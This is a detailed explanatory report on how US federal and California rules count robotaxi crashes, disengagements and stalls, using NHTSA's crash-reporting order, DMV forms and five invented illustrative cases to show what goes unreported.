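# What robotaxi reports count: crashes, disengagements and stalled cars

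## Why robotaxis stop, and who has to be told

A robotaxi carries paying passengers with no human driver inside. Software drives the car, and a company runs it as part of a fleet. Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 3,000 cars in February 2026 and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Tesla has run a smaller service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, and Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds its own robotaxis.

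Robotaxis sometimes stand still in a travel lane when they should be moving. Here, "stall" means any such stop, whatever the cause and however long it lasts. For years the main American reporting rules had no entry for stalls. Companies had to report crashes and, in California tests, disengagements, when a test driver or the system itself switched off autonomous mode after a failure or for safety. As a result, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses these cars, knew about immobilized ones only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing in June 2026. California began to change its rules in 2024 and changed them again in April 2026, so who has to be told about a stall now depends on when it happened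 as well as what happened.

### One stall, step by step

Suppose a robotaxi turns into a street where a road crew has set cones across half the width. Until now the software has been performing the dynamic driving task, which is the moment-to-moment work of driving. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the 2026 rules, lists that work as steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning maneuvers, and signaling to others. The task doesn't include choosing the destination and the waypoints, so the regulator doesn't consider a remote employee to be driving the car when they give it a new destination.

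At the cones, the car is working properly, but its software cannot tell whether the gap is open to traffic. Other cars stall because something has broken or because they have left their operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the company built the system. (Nuro, a developer in California, has permission to run in light to moderate fog, so thick fog would put its cars outside their domain.) People can also stall robotaxis on purpose, as activists did in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

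The car slows or stops, and the system sends a request for remote assistance, which is advice or a new instruction from a distant employee while the car still drives itself. Much of what outsiders know about this step comes from seven operators' replies to 14 questions that Senator Markey's office sent in February 2026. The replies are collected in a single file, which opens with *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from the truck developer Aurora. In Waymo's reply, its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, explains that no employee watches a particular car. A request goes to a pool of agents, who answer in "a matter of seconds" on average. The software keeps driving in the meantime, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before anyone has answered. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, roughly one for every 43 cars, which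 is enough only if few cars need help at the same moment.

Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car clean. If a car is stopped by traffic cones, an agent would look at the camera views and might suggest a path around them. The software checks the suggestion against what the sensors detect and can reject it or wait. McNamara cites a video in which a Waymo car waits before taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it, then backs up and rejoins the road once the way is clear. If the suggestion works, the car drives on.

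If it does not, the system falls back to a minimal risk condition. The California DMV defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The DMV's *Express Terms*, a marked-up draft of January 2026, shows this definition beside the older one, which required only a "low-risk operating condition". The new wording explicitly requires the car to stop but does not specify where. Companies aim for the side of the road. Zoox gives an automated pullover as its example of a minimal risk condition, and Waymo designs its cars to look for a safe place to pull over if the connection to the agents fails. A narrow street with parked cars on both sides may have no such place, and a car stopped in the lane can then satisfy the definition. The definition covers only the risk of a crash, not delays to buses or fire engines.

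A minimal risk condition is therefore different from a stall, though the two often coincide. A robotaxi that has ended its trip early and parked at the curb is in a minimal risk condition without blocking traffic. One that pauses in its lane for advice blocks the vehicles behind it, but arguably has not reached a minimal risk condition because it has not ended its trip.

If the software and the remote agents can't solve the problem, the company sends staff or a tow truck to move the car. At Waymo, a team of senior agents in the United States, the Event Response Team, arranges the towing and talks to the police and the passenger. A driver in an ordinary car would usually have dealt with the cones by then, well or badly, but a robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so it stays stuck until someone arrives.

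### Advice and remote driving

Remote driving is steering, braking or accelerating the car from a distance in real time. It differs from remote assistance in who performs the dynamic driving task, though the difference can be small in practice. Until 2026, the California DMV's rules had one category, the "remote operator", for a person who monitored the car from afar and might also be able to drive it. The new rules split this into the remote assistant and the remote driver. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department rewrote both definitions after companies objected that the draft did not match industry standards. It modeled them on J3016, the vocabulary of driving automation published by the engineering body SAE International.

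The companies give their remote employees different degrees of control. Zoox's employees, whom it calls tacticians, can assess a scene or propose a path but cannot drive the car. In Tesla's reply, Karen Steakley writes that an operator may take direct control, but only after every other remedy has failed and only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. The system then caps the speed at 10 mph. She says this lets the operator move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla field worker to recover it by hand.

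Waymo says its remote staff advise its cars but do not control them. McNamara writes that no one at the company can start driving a car remotely, but he also describes a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it off a fast road and onto the shoulder. Waymo evidently does not count this as remote driving. A regulator might, because the DMV's definition of a remote driver covers someone who performs even part of the driving task in real time. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. If such tools become a routine way to clear a lane, whether using them counts as driving will matter for reporting, because the DMV's newest reporting category, the vehicle immobilization, depends on whether somebody had to fetch or drive the car.

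### Who regulates what

Four kinds of public body share responsibility for all this, and the way they divide it in California can be confusing at first.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, investigates defects and handles recalls. The trade article *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* reports that one recall covered more than 1,200 Waymo cars over a software fault behind a series of minor crashes. NHTSA also collects crash reports under a 2021 order. Its investigations can cover how a car brakes as well as what it hits. In 2023, after several rear-end collisions, it opened an investigation into complaints that cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, braked hard for no good reason. It closed the investigation in August 2024 after a software recall.

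Whether a car may drive itself on California's roads is for the DMV to decide. The legislature gave it that job in 2012, and it has allowed tests with a driver since 2014 and driverless operation since April 2018. Its permission comes in stages:

- A drivered testing permit requires a test driver in the driver's seat.
- A driverless testing permit does not.
- A deployment permit takes the company out of testing and into commercial service.

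A company with either testing permit may carry members of the public but may not charge them. The older definition of deployment, reprinted in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, explicitly included transport services for a fee. Companies must now go through the stages in order, with 50,000 miles of testing at each for ordinary cars, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

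Few companies get as far as a deployment permit. In its lists of October and November 2026, the California DMV (2026) named 26 companies with permission to test with a driver, six with permission to test without one, and four with permission to deploy: Mercedes-Benz, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox. The Mercedes-Benz permit is not for robotaxis. It covers daytime freeway driving at up to 40 mph in a system that still needs a human driver. Tesla appeared only on the list for testing with a driver. Before 2026, the DMV required crash and disengagement reports only under testing permits, so a company that moved from testing to paid service had less paperwork to file with the department.

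To carry passengers, a robotaxi company needs authorization from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) as well as a DMV permit. The CPUC licenses charter carriers and treats robotaxi companies as one type. In 2018 it authorized two pilot programs, one for passenger service with a driver in the car and one for service without, according to its proposed decision of September 2026. The terms for charging fares date from a 2020 decision, as the CPUC (2026) noted in August when it approved a filing by Waymo. The CPUC's programs are separate from the DMV's and progress from pilot to deployment, with drivered and driverless versions of each. Only the deployment programs allow fares, and a company needs the DMV's deployment permit to enter them, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. The driverless programs also require a plan for keeping passengers safe.

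A company can be at different stages of the DMV and CPUC permit systems at the same time. Awan (2026) reported that in the spring of 2026, Nuro held a DMV permit to test with nobody at the wheel and a CPUC permit to carry passengers with a safety driver on board, but could not charge for rides. The CPUC also collects data from the companies it licenses, and its rules now include a category for stalls, called "stoppage events."

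California cities run the streets that robotaxis use, but they don't issue the permits. In January 2023, when San Francisco's county transportation authority wanted to keep Waymo from offering commercial service across the whole city, it had to write to the CPUC asking it to refuse. State law has since given local officials some tools. Emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their cars out of it within two minutes. Since July 2026, companies have also had to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. A police officer who sees a robotaxi break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which has 72 hours to pass it on to the DMV. The California State Assembly paper notes that the notice carries no specified penalty.

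This division of labor came under strain in August 2023, when the CPUC allowed Cruise to run a commercial service around the clock in San Francisco. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders and stalled at intersections, and one had collided with a fire truck. The city could complain, and the DMV could suspend or revoke Cruise's permit. The DMV had no formal power to do anything milder, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet. Under the 2026 rules, it can order such a cut or restrict where, when and in what weather a company operates.

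### Five test cases

Reporting rules are hard to compare in the abstract because each agency uses its own terms and thresholds. Applying every rule to the same events makes the comparison easier. The five events below are invented but plausible. In each, a robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat has stopped in a travel lane on a California street.

- **Case A.** The car blocks the lane for 12 minutes, until remote assistance gets it moving again.
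- **Case B.** The car blocks the lane for 40 minutes, until staff arrive and drive it away.
- **Case C.** The car holds up a fire engine for four minutes. The two vehicles never touch, and the car then resumes by itself.
- **Case D.** Another driver hits the stopped car from behind and does more than $1,000 of damage.
- **Case E.** Two other vehicles collide as one of them swerves around the stopped car. Neither touches it.

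To a driver stuck behind the car, A and B look much the same except for the length of the wait, but A ends when the car is given advice and B ends when it is retrieved. C is the shortest of the three stalls without a collision, and quite possibly the most dangerous, depending on where the fire engine was going. D and E both involve a crash while the robotaxi is standing still, but the robotaxi is struck in only one of them. The cases leave open whether the company holds a testing or a deployment permit, because under the rules before 2026 the type of permit alone could change who had to be told.

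## What counts as a crash

Until April 2026, a robotaxi crash in California could lead to two separate reports. One went to NHTSA under its 2021 Standing General Order. The other went to the DMV on form OL 316, but only if the car was operating under a testing permit. Both reports required a collision, so a car that blocked a street for an hour without causing one led to neither.

### The federal order

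Only companies named in NHTSA's order have to report crashes. Private owners and unlisted companies do not. NHTSA served the first version on 108 companies, including carmakers, software firms and ride-hailing companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). By May 2026 the list had 106 names, according to *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA's proposal to keep collecting the reports.

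NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, 2025, covers automated driving systems, which robotaxis use. It also covers Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays responsible, but the rules for those cars are looser. The rules below are for automated driving systems.

In this version, a crash is a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death. A company's car is involved if it takes part in the impact. Even if it touches nothing, it is also involved if it "contributes or is alleged to contribute" to another vehicle's impact through its steering, braking, acceleration or "other operational performance".

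The automated driving system must also have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. Without this window, a company could leave out a crash because a test driver had grabbed the wheel a second before impact. In its 2026 notice, NHTSA defends the 30 seconds as allowing for the time it takes to hand over control and for confusion about whether the human or the system is driving.

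How soon the report is due depends on the harm. A company has five calendar days if any of the following happened:

- Someone died or went to a hospital for treatment.
- Any vehicle in the crash struck a pedestrian, a cyclist or another vulnerable road user.
- An air bag deployed in any of the vehicles.
- The crash led to any of the vehicles being towed away.

Companies report less serious crashes monthly, by the 15th of the following month. A company must report such a crash if it can reasonably expect the property damage to exceed $1,000. Otherwise, it must report the crash only if its own car was the sole vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object. If the damage is $800, for example, the company must report a robotaxi that backs into a parked car, but not one that another driver hits while it is stopped.

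The reporting deadline runs from when the company has notice of the crash. NHTSA counts news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits as notice, as well as data from the car, even if the company hasn't verified the facts. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

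### What goes on the form

Every month, NHTSA publishes most of what the companies file. Each report identifies the company and the vehicle, and describes the road, the weather, the damage, the worst alleged injury and what the car was doing before the crash. It also has a free-text narrative.

Some fields are less informative than their names suggest. NHTSA's *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions* (2025), which describes the form before the 2025 amendment, defines "Mileage" as the odometer reading of the car in the crash, so the field doesn't show how far the fleet has driven. The "Driver / Operator Type" field has a value for remote staff, but it covers anyone able to provide remote driving, fallback or assistance, so it doesn't distinguish an employee who steers the car from one who only advises it.

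Companies have also filled in that field differently. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint that analyzes the federal files up to August 2026, found that Waymo enters "None" for its driverless cars, while Cruise entered the remote value. A researcher who took "None" to mean driverless would have selected 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024, 455 of them Waymo's.

The form records how the car was moving but not why it had stopped or how long it had been there. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a Waymo report of February 2026 that describes a crash between a Jaguar and a passenger car on a street at 00:54, in clear weather. It lists the Jaguar's movement as "Stopped". A tow truck removed the Jaguar, no air bag deployed, and nobody reported an injury. Those entries don't show whether the Jaguar was at a red light, picking somebody up or stuck.

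### From 2021 to 2026

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), dated June 29, 2021, set much tighter deadlines for the most serious crashes than today's. The first report was due within one day and an update within ten days, as Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021) explains. An amendment that August moved filing to a new web portal but did not change the reporting criteria, according to NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021).

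The next version, NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), took effect on May 15, 2023. It broadened "engaged" to include cases where somebody had tried to hand control to the system within 30 seconds of the crash (Ballard Spahr, 2023). It also introduced a five-day deadline for reporting crashes that involved a tow-away or an air bag deployment. Crashes that involved a death, a trip to the hospital or a vulnerable road user still had to be reported within one day.

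NHTSA issued the current version on April 24, 2025. It abolished the one-day deadline because, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet it, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. Companies also no longer had to file a monthly report when they had nothing to report, or report a crash that another company had already reported unless they had different information.

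For stalls, the most important change in 2025 was the damage threshold. Companies previously had to report every crash of a car with an engaged automated driving system, however small the damage. In the 2026 notice, NHTSA explains that it designed the new limits to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle struck a stationary automated car, because it had found these "fender bender" reports less likely to be useful. The agency acknowledges that automated technology can contribute to a crash while the car is standing still, but it relies on reports of more severe crashes to show when this happens. The order therefore no longer covers many of the minor collisions that a stalled car is likely to be in.

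NHTSA needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect information under the order, and the last three-year approval dated from March 2023. The agency asked for comments in March 2026, received fourteen, and announced in May that it would keep the order in its current form and seek approval for three more years. The order itself expires in April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

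The 2025 version of the order was still current in late 2026. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives*, a review dated November 19, 2026, describes a proposal on lighting for automated vehicles and a series of workshops but mentions no amendment to the order.

### OL 316 and the missing crashes

California's own crash reporting rule was broader in that it covered any collision on a public road that damaged property or injured or killed someone, with no minimum amount of damage. A company had 10 days to file the report, called an OL 316. The rule was narrower in that it did not cover cars in service under a deployment permit.

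The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, compared Waymo's DMV reports for 2024 and 2025 with crashes known from other sources. It found several that Waymo had not reported to the DMV:

- On January 19, 2025, a six-car crash in the South of Market district killed a man and his dog and damaged a Waymo car.
- On February 16, 2025, a cyclist hit a door that Waymo passengers had opened into a bike lane and was thrown against a second Waymo car, according to her lawsuit.
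- In the fall of 2025, a Waymo car ran over KitKat, a well-known cat from a corner store in the Mission District.
- On November 30, 2025, a Waymo car hit a dog, which its owners later had put down.

Waymo was not clearly at fault in any of these incidents, and it does not seem to have broken the reporting rules. A DMV spokesperson told The Frisc that the company did not have to report the two animals. Waymo spokesperson Julia Ilina said most of the company's driving in California was commercial deployment rather than testing.

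The crashes Waymo did report make the files harder to interpret. It told the DMV about a collision with a raccoon on Highway 280, with a human at the wheel, and about a car in self-driving mode that ran over a vacuum cleaner. Waymo held all three DMV permits, and the department would not clarify which permit the company was driving under at which times. The California State Assembly paper notes that the DMV still received crash data from deployed cars, but the missing crashes show that this data could be incomplete, and a researcher who used the OL 316 files to count Waymo's crashes would have counted too few.

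The federal order applies regardless of the state permit, and the crashes involving the cat, the dog and the cyclist are all in NHTSA's database. Since April 28, 2026, California has required crash reports in the federal format under both testing and deployment permits. State lawmakers doubted that the federal database would last, but California's requirement will remain in force even if NHTSA withdraws its order. If California follows the federal damage criteria as well as the format, a bump that does $700 of damage to a stationary test car, which used to require an OL 316, is no longer reported to the DMV.

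### The five cases

The table applies the crash rules to the five test cases. It leaves out the separate stall reports that two California agencies now collect.

| Case | Federal order since June 2025 | OL 316 before April 28, 2026 | DMV crash report since April 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12 minutes, ended by advice | No | No | No |
| B: 40 minutes, ended by retrieval | No | No | No |
| C: fire engine held up for four minutes | No | No | No |
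| D: stopped car hit from behind, more than $1,000 of damage | Yes, in the monthly report | Yes under a testing permit, no under a deployment permit | Yes, under either permit |
| E: two other vehicles collide | Yes, if the stop contributed or someone alleges it did, and the harm is large enough | Arguable under a testing permit, no under a deployment permit | As under the federal order |

Cases A, B and C fail at the first step because there is no impact. The length of the stall and the delay to the fire engine make no difference. Even if a patient had died because the engine arrived four minutes late, the order would not apply, since it covers only deaths that result from a crash.

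D is a crash under every version of the federal order, provided that the system was engaged within the 30 seconds. A robotaxi waiting for remote assistance would normally meet that condition. It might not if a field worker had switched it to manual control a minute before the other driver hit it. The $1,000 matters too. With $800 of damage and no injury, D would have been reportable until June 2025 and would not be today. In practice robotaxis may exceed the threshold easily, because even a light bump can damage their expensive sensors, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* points out. (IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a research body that insurers fund.)

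A tow would move D from the monthly report to the five-day one. Jang counted 791 crashes in the federal files in which only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. Automated cars are disproportionately the stationary vehicle in these crashes, so they should be towed less often if damage were the only reason for a tow. Jang attributes the difference to companies retrieving any car that cannot resume driving itself, damaged or not. The tow-away entry therefore partly records immobilized cars, but only those that were also in a crash.

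E is the hard case. The definition of a crash covers a car that nobody touches if it contributed to the crash, and a car that brakes to a halt in a travel lane has arguably contributed through its "braking" or "other operational performance". An allegation that it contributed is also enough, and the company has notice if one of the two drivers complains to it that the robotaxi forced them to swerve. If neither driver complains and the company doesn't connect the crash to its car, it may never report it. Because the robotaxi struck nothing, the exception for low-damage crashes does not apply, so E is reportable only if it involves more than $1,000 of damage or meets one of the five-day triggers.

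Tesla's filings include some stalls because the cars later hit something. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* relays an analysis by the news site Electrek of 36 reports on Tesla's robotaxis. In August 2026, a robotaxi stopped on a residential street in Dallas between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. A remote operator took control and drove it into the SUV at about 0.4 mph. The damage may have been slight, but the Tesla was the striking car, so the $1,000 threshold did not apply. In July 2025, the safety operator on board could not get a car in Austin to move, and a remote operator then drove it over a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. If the remote operators had avoided the SUV and the fence, the order would not have required Tesla to report the stalls.

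### How many of the cars were standing still?

NHTSA staff examined 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which the automated driving system had been engaged within the 30-second window (Wiacek 2026, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*). They counted each crash once, even if several companies had reported it, and used the coded fields and the narratives to classify the type of crash and the car's movement. The automated car was stopped in about 60% of the crashes with the system engaged.

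In most of the common crash types, the other vehicle usually hit the automated one. Of the 1,437 crashes involving light vehicles, 31% were rear-end collisions, and in 97% of those the other vehicle ran into the automated one. Another 21% were sideswipes between vehicles traveling in the same direction, and the other vehicle struck the automated one in 94% of them. In another 191 crashes, the other vehicle backed into the automated one.

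Earlier crash reports show the same pattern. Jang cites a 2017 study of the DMV's first reports, from 2014 to 2017, which found that most of the crashes were rear-end collisions in which the automated car was hit while stopped or nearly stopped. An academic analysis cited by the California State Assembly found that rear-end collisions made up 58% of the crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022.

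The 60% can't be a measure of stalls, because a car spends much of a city trip standing still for good reasons, and a driver looking at a phone can hit it at a red light as easily as in the middle of a block. For the rear-end collisions, Wiacek's team also classified what the automated car had been responding to: red lights, traffic jams, stop signs, yielding to other traffic or the police, slowing for a vehicle or pedestrian, and "other". A stall would have to go under "other", along with everything else that didn't fit.

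Comparing robotaxis with human drivers helps a little. Jang used a language model to sort the federal narratives into the crash types that NHTSA uses for ordinary police-reported crashes, then compared driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with human ones. In rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle was stationary at impact 52% of the time, and the human-driven one 65%. Being stopped when someone runs into you from behind is thus normal and no sign of a stall. The gap appears elsewhere:

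| Crash type | Automated vehicle stationary at impact | Human-driven vehicle stationary at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 52% | 65% |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 65% | 6% |
| Turning into another vehicle's path | 42% | 5% |
| Straight paths crossing | 20% | 0.4% |

Robotaxis were apparently stopped in places and at times when human drivers would have been moving. Stalls could explain part of this, as could cautious pauses at junctions and stops to pick up passengers, which Wiacek's team recorded as a separate movement in the sideswipe crashes. The federal data can't separate these explanations.

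The share of reported crashes in which the robotaxi was stationary will probably also fall from 2025 onward, even if the cars behave no differently, because the new damage threshold excludes minor strikes on stationary cars. Wiacek's data end in the month the threshold took effect. A lower share in a future analysis would not by itself show that robotaxis had become less likely to stop in awkward places.

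### Why NHTSA counts only crashes

NHTSA uses the order to find defects. Before 2021, it relied on manufacturers' quarterly "early warning" reports, which did not identify vehicles with automated driving and covered deaths and injuries only when a third party had claimed or alleged a defect. Companies that operated automated cars but didn't make them generally did not have to file these reports. A report within five days is much more useful to an investigator who wants to examine a serious crash while the evidence is fresh, even without a complete record of the fleet's behavior.

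A crash is also relatively easy to verify. NHTSA wanted a definition that would leave companies few subjective judgments, and it checks their reports against police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints. Stalls are harder to define. A car that waits 20 seconds at a junction may be stuck or sensibly cautious, and the company would have to decide when it should have moved. This difficulty is more a reason to write a stall rule carefully than to have none, since companies can tell from a car's logs how long it stood still and know when they have sent someone to retrieve it.

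NHTSA expects 67 companies to file about 5,425 reports a year on crashes of automated driving systems, and allows two hours for each. With Level 2 reports and updates, the total comes to 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous approval. The agency refused to add near-misses because of the extra work, although California now collects reports of hard braking from test cars. NHTSA did not separately estimate the time needed to report stalls.

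NHTSA can also act without a crash report. Under the order, the agency will consider "non-crash incidents" and may open investigations into them. It has investigated immobilized Cruise cars. In July 2026, the agency's head told self-driving companies that they must quickly address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. So NHTSA could still act on Case C, but someone other than the company would probably have to tell the agency about it.

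### What the critics want, and what the data leave out

Consumer Reports, the product-testing organization, supports the order but wants it to be stricter. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, its response to the renewal, it objects that companies may claim the narrative as confidential business information. They may also claim the software version and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. The objection is especially strong for stalls, because the narrative is the only part of the form likely to explain why a car had stopped.

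An unredacted narrative may not explain it either, because the company writes the account itself. The Frisc noticed that Waymo writes in its DMV reports that vehicles "make contact", never that they crash or collide. Jang examined 112 federal reports whose coded fields recorded an air bag deployment and found at least 20 whose narratives did not mention it. So a reader can't assume that a company would have mentioned a long stall before the impact.

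Consumer Reports also criticizes the rule that a company need report only the crashes it has notice of. It cites Ford, which learned of one fatal crash involving BlueCruise, its Level 2 system, from a social media post two weeks later and of another from federal investigators after a month, although it was collecting data from its cars for other purposes. Consumer Reports wants companies to have a duty to identify crashes whenever they have the technical means. This matters less for robotaxis, because their operators watch their fleets closely and will usually know when something has hit a car. It could still matter in Case E, where the car's cameras may have recorded a collision that no employee has looked at.

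NHTSA also cautions on the web page where it publishes the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that reports may be incomplete or unverified and that several may describe the same crash. When preparing the reports from 2021 to 2024 for a comparison with human drivers, IIHS researchers first removed hundreds of redundant records. They then excluded about a quarter of the reported crashes because the incident happened off public roads, the automation was not engaged, or no crash had actually occurred.

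The most serious omission is mileage. Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many cars they run or how far they drive, so the files cannot be used to calculate a crash rate. The California State Assembly paper counts 927 crash reports in the twelve months before June 2026, and that number would rise as fleets grew even if each car became safer. In 2026, commenters asked NHTSA to collect total mileage. The agency declined, saying that the order is meant to give early warning and was never meant to produce "scorecards" for comparing technologies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates.

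## What counted as a disengagement

California's disengagement reports included mileage, which the federal crash files lack, so anyone could divide a company's test miles by its disengagements and get what looked like a measure of reliability. Campaigners were still doing this in February 2026, two months before the DMV abolished the reports. The figure was a poor measure of stalls, because a robotaxi could stand in a lane for an hour without disengaging.

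### The definition, clause by clause

The old rule was section 227.50 of the state's testing regulations, printed in the California Code of Regulations as *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*. It defined a disengagement as "a deactivation of the autonomous mode" in one of three situations:

- Somebody or something detected a failure of the autonomous technology.
- Safe operation required the test driver to switch off autonomous mode and take "immediate manual control".
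- In a driverless car, the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required the technology to be off.

All three required an actual deactivation of autonomous mode. Under the old definition, shown in the California DMV's marked-up draft of January 2026, a car was in autonomous mode whenever it operated with "the autonomous technology engaged", whether or not it was moving or a person was supervising.

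A deactivation also had to happen for one of the listed reasons to count. If a test driver took the wheel because their shift was over, the company didn't have to report it. Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, read the rule this way in its first report, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. It counted the times when the software detected a failure and handed control to the driver, and the times when the driver took over for safety. Google's drivers took 0.84 seconds on average to respond when the car signaled for an immediate takeover. Counting disengagements suited a car with a trained person ready at the wheel much better than one with nobody inside.

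Companies reported by January 1 each year on the twelve months ending November 30. For each disengagement, they gave the type of road, whether the car had a driver, who or what initiated it, and a description of the cause in plain language. They also gave each car's monthly mileage in autonomous mode. The rule didn't require them to record how long a car then stood still or how it left the lane.

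The duty to report disengagements applied only to the two testing permits. The California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, a bill in the 2023–2024 session, would have extended it to deployed cars from July 31, 2025, and let members of the public file incident reports if they had direct evidence. The extension did not happen, and in February 2026 the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) still listed deployed cars as exempt. By then the exemption probably covered most robotaxi driving in the state. The California State Assembly paper puts Waymo's mileage at 61.5 million between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, while all companies combined logged just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

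### Cases A, B and C

When a driverless car stops at a row of cones and requests advice from a remote assistant, its software is still monitoring the road and holding the brakes, so the autonomous mode is still on. If the assistant suggests a route and the software follows it, the mode stays on throughout and the stop doesn't count as a disengagement, however long the car waited.

| Case | Testing permit, old rule | Deployment permit, old rule |
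|---|---|---|
| A: 12 minutes, ended by advice | No, if the automation stayed on | No |
| B: 40 minutes, ended by retrieval | Arguable | No |
| C: fire engine held up for four minutes | No, if the automation stayed on | No |

Case A is unclear because it depends on what the software did while the car was waiting. If the system shut itself off when it got stuck and restarted once it had advice, that would be a deactivation, and the company would have to decide whether a failure had caused it. The section didn't define "failure". A broken sensor clearly qualifies, but it is less obvious that working software has failed when it can't tell whether a lane is open. Two companies could therefore have the same stall and report it differently.

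In Case B, the staff have to deactivate autonomous mode to drive the car away. Whether the company had to report this depended on the reason for the deactivation. If a fault had stopped the car, the company had to report it. If the cones had only confused the car, the company could argue that its staff had switched off a working system to collect the car. The DMV could reply that a car blocking a lane for 40 minutes endangers the public, so safety required the deactivation. Even if the company reported Case B, it would not have had to mention the 40 minutes. The list of possible initiators was also a poor fit, since it included the technology, the test driver, the remote operator and the passenger, but not staff sent to retrieve the car.

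Case C is clearer. Public safety arguably required someone to switch off the automation and move the car out of the fire engine's way, but nobody did. The car resumed by itself, so the company had no deactivation to report. If a firefighter had disabled the car and pushed it aside, the company might have had to report a disengagement.

### Failure and prudence in one number

When a test driver was on board, a counted disengagement could reflect either a serious software failure or a sensible precaution by the driver. Suppose a car approaches a cyclist a little fast and the driver brakes. The software might have slowed down a moment later, or it might have hit the cyclist, but a careful driver doesn't wait to find out. If the company judges that safety required the takeover, it counts a disengagement in either case.

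Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026) shows how people used the numbers. Consumer Watchdog is an advocacy group, and the same press release attacks a ballot measure from Uber, Nuro's partner. It calculated these rates from the last annual reports:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
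| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog concluded that Nuro's cars couldn't go 700 miles "without human intervention", which is too strong. The 646 miles are an average, so some stretches must have been longer. The count also leaves out remote advice, which is a form of human intervention. Nuro's figure had been 2,044 miles the year before. Its software may have become worse, but the company may also have moved its tests to harder streets or told its drivers to take over sooner. The rate alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

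The California DMV warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. Taken literally, the table would also make Zoox three times as reliable as Waymo, but Zoox's result is based on only 20 events. Five additional cautious takeovers would have reduced it to about 48,500 miles per disengagement.

A developer could improve its disengagement rate by improving the software, but also by testing on easier roads, telling its drivers to wait a little longer before intervening, or interpreting narrowly when safety "required" a takeover. Waiting longer would make the tests more dangerous while making the report look better. The reports contain only the takeovers that the company considered reportable, so it is hard to tell from them whether any company did this.

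For driverless cars, stopping in the lane and waiting with the automation on led to a lower count than detecting a fault and shutting the system off, because only the shutdown was counted as a disengagement.

### The proposal to count more

In April 2025, the California DMV proposed keeping the disengagement reports and making them much broader. Its later draft still contains the proposal as deleted text. For cars with a test driver, the proposal would have added any takeover the driver considered appropriate and any deactivation to avoid leaving the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to drive. It would also have added fallback maneuvers in which the system brought the car to a minimal risk condition. A car can make such a stop without switching off its automation, so the stop itself could have counted as a disengagement.

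For driverless cars, the draft listed five occurrences:

- A first responder drove the car manually, except in training.
- The car blocked an active emergency vehicle or a police or fire station.
- The car stopped on heavy rail tracks.
- The car interfered with the scene of an active emergency.
- Several cars from the same company obstructed traffic on one road.

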